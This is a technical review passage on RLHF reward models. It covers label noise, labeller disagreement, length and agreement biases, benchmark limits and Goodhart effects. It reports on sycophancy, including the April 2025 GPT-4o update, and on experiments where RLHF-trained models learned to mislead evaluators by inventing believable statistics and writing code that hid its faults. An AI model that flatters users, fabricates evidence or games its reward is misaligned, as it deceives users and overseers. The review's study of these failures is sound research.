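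Luo and colleagues used a simulation to separate the effects of random and systematic labelling errors. The true reward was a weighted sum of features, so they could measure the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. Random flips, at rates averaging 25%, raised it to about 22 degrees. When the same number of flips depended on a feature unrelated to true quality, it rose to about 34 degrees. A standard correction for a known flip rate brought the learned weights closer to their true size in both cases but did not change the angles.

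### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested the effect of flipping preference labels in four datasets, using language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models' accuracy largely held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, they kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

These percentages overstate how well the models held up, because random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would still achieve 71% of that. The lowest result, 79%, came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was 70%, it had lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

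HH-RLHF also contained labelling errors before any labels were deliberately flipped. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% of all the labels at random brings the share of wrong labels to 40%.

The models' confidence changed more steadily than their accuracy. Their predictions moved towards 50%, as the formula implies, which improved calibration. The researchers grouped predictions by stated probability and compared that probability with how often the predictions were correct. For UltraFeedback, the average gap fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped. Better calibration doesn't indicate a better reward model here, since a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better.

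Wu measured how the average margin on HH-RLHF shrank as labels were flipped. It halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and at 33% for Gemma 2, which has 2 billion. The formula predicts halving at 25% for small margins and 19% for a margin of 2.20, so DeBERTa's margin halved earlier than predicted and Gemma 2's later. DeBERTa's accuracy, however, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%.

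With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's preferred answer changed on 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell only slightly because nearly as many choices went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of them would probably have changed even if the model had been retrained on clean data. The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

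*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, fell from 84.3% with no added noise to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. A random label is right about half the time, so these replacements are equivalent to flipping roughly 12.5% and 25% of the labels.

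### Why the finished model can suffer more

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) seem to contradict these results in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They warn in their summary that increasing noise by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 points. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in dialogues. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to produce the correct labels, then added noise. After training, they used the same reward model to judge the policy against the model it had started from.

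The 30-point figure applies only to very noisy data. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, and the losses of 20 to 30 points appeared above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat the initial policy more than half the time. Xu and colleagues repeat the 30-point figure without limiting it to very noisy data, which makes DPO sound far more fragile than it was in the experiment.

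The two full sets of results follow much the same pattern, with a slow decline at first and then a collapse as the flip rate approaches 50%. The number of labels needed, worked out above, also changes slowly at first and then rises steeply. Going from 10% to 20% flips requires less than twice as many labels, while going from 40% to 45% requires four times as many. A dataset of fixed size can therefore absorb the first increase much more easily than the second.

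A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, so halving every margin between scores leaves its accuracy unchanged. But a policy trained on those scores at a fixed β also depends on the size of the margins.

In a newer experiment, Luo and colleagues also found losses at modest flip rates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped, then compared it with the same model trained on unflipped labels. A separate reward model judged answers to 2,000 prompts.

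| Labels flipped | Win rate against training on unflipped labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

Flipping the first 10% of labels lowered the finished policy's performance by about four points, so no error rate is obviously safe for the policy, even one that would barely change a reward model's accuracy. Some corrected loss functions reversed all of the damage in this experiment.

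Which labels are wrong may matter as much as how many. Gao and colleagues tested three types of noise: uniform flips, flips concentrated on closely matched pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. All three did similar harm at equal noise rates. Wu, however, found that the choice of pairs made a large difference. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed which response DeBERTa scored higher on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed the result on 23% of test pairs.

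Much of this disagreement is probably because the studies' flip rates fell on different sides of 0.5. In all three of Gao and colleagues' schemes, the better answer in any pair remained more likely to win, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, a flip rate of 100%. It is less obvious why reversing the close pairs did more harm than reversing the clear ones, since a reversed label on a clear pair produces a larger loss. Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns most from close pairs. If this holds beyond HH-RLHF, reward models learn most from the pairs on which labellers are least reliable.

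### When labellers want different things

The flip formula assumes that every pair has a correct label. When people want different things, a reward model has to combine their preferences, and the standard loss does this in a way its users may never have chosen.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer to the same prompt. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

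Labellers can disagree without any of them making a mistake. For example, a prompt may have three sound answers, one brief, one thorough and one rambling. Six labellers in ten prefer short answers and rank them brief, thorough, rambling. The other four prefer detail and rank them thorough, rambling, brief.

| | Beats brief | Beats thorough | Beats rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
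| Thorough | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A majority prefers the brief answer to each of the others, yet the thorough one has the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares scores the thorough answer 0.31 higher than the brief one. It predicts that 58% of people prefer the thorough answer to the brief one, although 60% prefer the brief one. If nobody had compared the rambling answer with anything, the brief answer would have scored 0.41 higher than the thorough one.

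This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks the thorough answer last. But the outcome depends on which other answers happened to be in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO and gives an example with two equally common types of user. Raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO prefers. No amount of extra data removes the effect.

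Labellers can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the six who like brevity pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the thorough one, the thorough answer's Borda count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, and the brief answer would win with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, a well-known weakness of Borda voting.

A different problem is that comparisons record how many people prefer an answer but largely miss how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80 users worse off by one unit each and the other 20 better off by 20 units each. The average benefit is 3.2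 units per user, but the labels still favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20. The labels would be the same if the 20 users gained only one unit each.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover the average benefit from them, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result when each person's choices are noisy, and conclude that developers need some information about who gave each label. Knowing which labels came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

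There is a case for underweighting extreme preferences, because catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues accept. They also show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss for a pair in which a labeller chose A over B is

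loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the loss is minus the log of the probability that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. If labels about an answer conflict in ways its text can't explain, training can widen that answer's score distribution. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores and can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. The spread of a score distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty.

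The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Pooling the two sets hides which criterion was used for each label, but the method still detected the conflict between them. The model could attribute 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves on the helpfulness labels, 77% on the harmlessness labels and only 53% on the pooled data.

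The reward models then scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful reply above the safe one. A cautious variant ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their score distribution, which marks down any answer that someone might consider very bad.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
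|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution had higher jailbreak rates than the standard model until the researchers switched to the cautious ranking. With that ranking, the categorical version had roughly half the standard model's rate but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. These results come from reward models' rankings, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on them. A developer who knows which question each label answers could also train two reward models and combine them explicitly, so the method is most useful when nobody recorded that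 context.

### Why measured accuracy has a ceiling

Most of the accuracy figures above come from test labels that contain errors and disagreements of their own. If a reward model orders a share a of the pairs correctly, and the test labels have an independent flip rate of ε, its measured accuracy is

measured accuracy = (1 − 2ε)a + ε

The flip formula also applies here, with the reward model in place of the careful judge. A perfect model scores only 1 − ε, or 84% when ε is 0.16. A measured accuracy of 70% means that the model is right on 79% of pairs if ε is 0.16, and on 90% if ε is 0.25. Measured differences between models shrink as well. At ε = 0.25, a real improvement of ten points shows up as five, and the 0.9-point drop that Wu measured would correspond to a real loss of about 1.8 points.

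Honest disagreement between labellers limits accuracy in the same way. If 90% of people prefer A, a model that always predicts A is wrong about one label in ten, and no model can do better. The rate at which labellers agree gives a rough idea of the limit. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time. When two labellers from the same group agree that often, the best possible accuracy on the group's labels is between 73% and 84%. It is 84% if all pairs are equally difficult, and 73% if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. A reward model that scores 75% on such a test could be close to the limit or as much as nine points below it.

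The ceiling formula fails when the reward model has learned the same mistakes that the test labels contain. On a pair that labellers misjudge 60% of the time, 58% of the test labels favour B. A reward model that correctly prefers A will match 42% of the labels, while one that has learned to overvalue polish as the labellers do will match 58%. A developer who chooses between the two models by their test accuracy on pairs like this will therefore choose the worse one.

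## Faults that reward models learn from biased labels and thin data

A preference label records which answer someone chose, but not why. A reward model has to infer the reason from the differences that tend to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Some of these, such as length or a confident tone, may have little to do with quality.

Suppose the reward depends on two features of an answer, each either present (1) or absent (0):

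r = w_c × correct + w_p × polished

If one answer in every training pair is both correct and polished, the other is neither, and 90% of labels favour the better answer, the loss is lowest when the model scores the better answer 2.20 higher. The weights on correctness (w_c) and polish (w_p) must then add up to 2.20, but every way of dividing that total fits the labels equally well. A model with all the weight on correctness scores answer A (correct but plain) 2.20 above answer B (polished but wrong), while a model with all the weight on polish does the reverse. The data give no reason to prefer the first model, and polish is usually easier to detect than correctness.

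Real datasets contain some pairs that separate the two features. Suppose 5% of pairs resemble A and B, and 90% of the labels on them favour the correct answer. The loss now has a single minimum, with all the weight on correctness. But a model that scores only polish still agrees with 86% of the labels, compared with 90% for a model that scores only correctness. A developer could easily attribute the four-point difference to noise.

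Collecting more pairs like A and B would solve this problem if labellers judged them well. But if seven in ten labellers choose B, the best-fitting weights are 1.52 for polish and 0.68 for correctness.

### Length

The best-documented surface feature is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack uses upvotes on technical answers. RLCD has no labellers. Instead, a language model writes one answer normally and another under an instruction, for example, to be unhelpful.

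| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT labels favour longer answers only slightly. A model that could see only which answer was longer would learn a margin of 0.23. Length could still account for about half the variation in reward because the reward model had learned so little else. Its margins on most training pairs stayed near zero. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, including in most of its confident mistakes.

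Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training to estimate how much of the reward gain came from length. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. In comparisons judged by language models instead of people, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, while the policy trained on the learned reward beat it 58% of the time. On the other two datasets, the policy trained with the length formula did one percentage point better than the one trained with the reward model.

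The researchers acknowledge that the simulated judges may favour long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than training on the length formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

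They also removed pairs until long and short answers won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack the correlation also disappeared, and accuracy fell to 61.9%. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the labels no longer favoured longer answers.

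The fault therefore lies in both the labels and the reward model. The labels mildly favour longer answers, which is partly reasonable because a longer answer can hold more information. The reward model learns to score answers mainly by length, and on RLCD it still did so when the labels no longer favoured longer answers.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, then used logistic regression to predict from those features which answer people preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs,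 about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so the labels reward both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is wrong.

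Researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored the answers with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

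These figures come from a stress test in which the researchers picked each false answer from 4,096 candidates by taking the one that a related reward model scored highest. The 95% figure also comes from comparing a developed argument with a correction that gives no details, so it may partly reflect a preference for explanation.

Crowd workers who compared the same false answers with corrections that included explanations usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were not the users whose mistaken beliefs the false answers flattered. Their errors therefore look like failures to spot a well-argued falsehood, and more labels from people in the same position would not remove those errors.

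The reward model itself also appeared to give truth too little weight by default. When the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the model selected fewer sycophantic responses, which suggests it could identify many of the truthful ones.

Sycophancy also has sources other than reward models. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and only some forms increased during reinforcement learning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 open models at successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every later one. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up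 firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimisation, so this result alone does not show that preference labels are the cause.

### Assertive wording

Confident wording affects the labels before any reward model is trained on them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make several language models answer the same prompts in different styles, including a cautious one and an authoritative one. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves.

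| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers and researchers ranked the three styles by error rate in opposite orders. Cautious answers contained the fewest errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowd workers marked them as wrong most often. In authoritative answers, crowd workers found errors at about one-eleventh of the researchers' rate. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were looking for, but the gap on authoritative answers is too large for these limits to explain.

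Even the errors that people notice may have little effect on quality ratings. In an earlier part of the study, one group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 texts while another group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

Hosking and colleagues did not train a reward model, but one that reproduced these judgements perfectly would reward confident errors, because the fault is in the labels. They compared two finished models and found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

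### Searching for biases automatically

Newer reward models still have these faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found two less familiar biases, towards the style of particular language models and towards the order in which answers appear. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five stylistic biases, including one related to the number of paragraph breaks. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that policies also exploit markdown formatting, emojis and certain short phrases.

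Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the reward model's biases to that language model rather than to the preference data. Two developers who train on the same preference pairs could therefore get reward models with different biases if they start from different language models.

A researcher who already suspects a bias can test for it with matched answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a reward model suspected of favouring answers that contained the word "AI". The researchers took 1,000 prompts not used in its training and had GPT-4.1-mini write two similar answers to each, one with the word and one without. The reward model scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs, by 0.61 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.61 means that about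 65% of people would choose the answer with the word. Four outside reward models more often scored the answer without the word higher, so the answers with it were probably not simply better.

Matched answers can confirm a suspected bias, but someone has to suspect it first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for possible biases. It scores 50 preference pairs with the reward model under test and generates possible reasons for each result. A reason counts as a potential bias only if the reward model disagreed with a clear human preference on that pair and changing the suspected feature changes the score as predicted, in both directions. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the remaining reasons.

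The second check matters because a language model can invent a plausible reason for almost any score. The first check limits what the method can find, because a bias that labellers share with the reward model produces no disagreement. The search would therefore miss a preference for assertively stated errors like the one Hosking and colleagues found. It can also miss rare biases, since a feature that decides one pair in 50 has about a 36% chance of deciding none in a sample of 50 pairs.

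### When training makes errors harder to spot

A reward model that shares its evaluators' weaknesses could teach a policy to exploit those weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

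The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

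Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
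| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. Approval rose mainly because wrong answers became more convincing, and in the first reading experiment the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. Carelessness does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

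The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which had not been used in training. Its faulty programs could pass all of those tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the change. However, the programming result does not directly concern a learned reward model, and all the policies had only about 7 billion parameters. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more errors.

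The programming reward's correlation with human evaluators was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. A developer who checked the reward only against human judgement would have found little wrong with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar fault reached the public in ChatGPT when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback.

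OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, and that the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

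A hypothetical example shows how a modest addition can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. If feedback has a weight of 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.4, but at 40% the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With both rewards unchanged, the preferred answer switches when the weight passes one-third.

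OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem or failed to stop it:

- Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a small trial with real users, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and the testing instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

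The company released the update based on the trial's results, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are similar to the signal that had been added to training. If users reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The explanation is still OpenAI's own early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that removes only the new reward, so it is unknown how much of the effect that reward caused.

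### How researchers test reward models

The usual test is to give a reward model answers of known quality and count how often it scores the better one higher. RewardBench did this with pairs of answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) made the test harder by testing for sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to differences in style.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first version's pairs of answers with groups of four, one right and three wrong, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The format alone lowers scores. A model that orders nine pairs in ten correctly would pick the right answer from four only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which makes it less likely that developers have already tuned their models to them. Leading reward models scored about 20 points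 lower than on the first version.

Five of the six sections cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions (such as avoiding a certain letter), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training may push the policy towards naming one particular colour.

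The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on exact instructions. Their benchmark has no section on sycophancy, which may be one reason Fein and colleagues still found it in top reward models.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, with each model used to select the best of 16 answers to each prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. *RM-Bench* also reports that reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

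Reward models' benchmark scores were much weaker predictors of how well policies performed after PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor results, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 on the same tasks.

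A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. The researchers therefore recommend applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

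The earlier paper *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports an even worse result for the first RewardBench. Among top reward models, higher scores were correlated with worse policies after training, possibly because developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench, which matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own.

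### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking, which is what benchmarks measure. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the current policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers:

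Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

If the answers a policy usually writes all get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3). Low variance makes the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the policy, very small. The gradient also can't grow quickly after a slow start, because the higher derivatives are small too.

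This can undermine an accurate model, as an example with a third answer, C, shows. C is gibberish, and the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. The policy writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairs ordered correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.00 | 0.99 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Second reward model | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

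The first reward model ranks every answer correctly, but nearly all the difference in its rewards is between the good answers and one that the policy never writes. Its reward variance is 40,000 times smaller than the second model's, so the theorem's minimum training time is about 34 times longer. Even unlimited training would not help much, because with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution from the first part of the report gives odds of only 1.1 to 1 for A over B. Training with the second reward model leads the policy to write A, even though that model wrongly ranks gibberish above B.

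Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version, in which training is arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and faster with an almost completely inaccurate one. The theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and it shows only that such reward models exist. Their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the practical point that a more accurate reward model is not always better for training. In some cases, training on a learned reward with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

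High variance does not by itself make a reward model good, since one that strongly favours flattery also has high variance. Multiplying every score by a constant is not a solution either, because a single multiplier cannot repair a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Razin and colleagues normalised the scores in their experiments so that scale alone could not decide the outcome.

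Variance also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example had often written C, the first reward model would have given it a strong signal to stop doing so. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. This may explain part of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found, though differences in training data could also be responsible. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers cannot measure this variance, but developers can estimate it by sampling several answers per prompt from their own policy and scoring them.

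## How optimisation magnifies reward errors

A reward model whose errors average zero still overrates the answers that optimisation selects. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. An answer chosen at random has an expected error of zero. If the system instead returns the answer with the highest reward out of 16, that answer's reward averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is true quality and 1.25 is error.

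The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. Quality plus error has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. How much of a score s is real depends on the two variances:

E[quality | score = s] = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of the winning score is real on average, however many answers the system samples.

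| Answers sampled | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average quality if chosen by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A noisier reward model can appear to give better results, and a developer who watched only the reward would then choose it. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers gets an average reward of 3.95, but its true quality averages only 0.79.

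In this example, however, sampling more answers always improves true quality, though by less than the score rises. Independent normal errors can therefore explain disappointing gains, but a decline in true quality requires errors that have a different distribution or are related to quality.

### When a few errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimisation depends heavily on how the reward errors are distributed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper focuses on heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A power law such as P(error > x) = 1/x² has a heavy tail, while a normal distribution has a light one.

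If quality and error are both standard normal, an answer that scores 10 most likely has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5. An answer with both above 5 is roughly ten billion times as likely as one with an error above 10. If the error follows the power law instead, one answer in 100 has an error above 10, so such an error is nearly 900,000 times as likely as a quality and an error both above 5. An answer that scores 10 is then almost certainly an ordinary answer with a huge error.

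Kwa and colleagues prove a general result about systems that accept only answers whose reward exceeds some threshold. If error and quality are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of accepted answers back to the average for all answers. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the tails are light enough, such as those of a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality instead grows without limit.

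The reassuring result depends on error being independent of quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality is standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of average quality have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A mediocre answer can reach a score of 10 with an error of about 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, while an excellent answer would need a quality 10 standard deviations above average. Very high scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre answers, and selecting for even higher scores can't raise expected quality more than one standard deviation above average.

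### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may offer little protection. A policy can stay very close to the reference model and still collect a large undeserved reward by occasionally producing an answer that the reward model greatly overrates.

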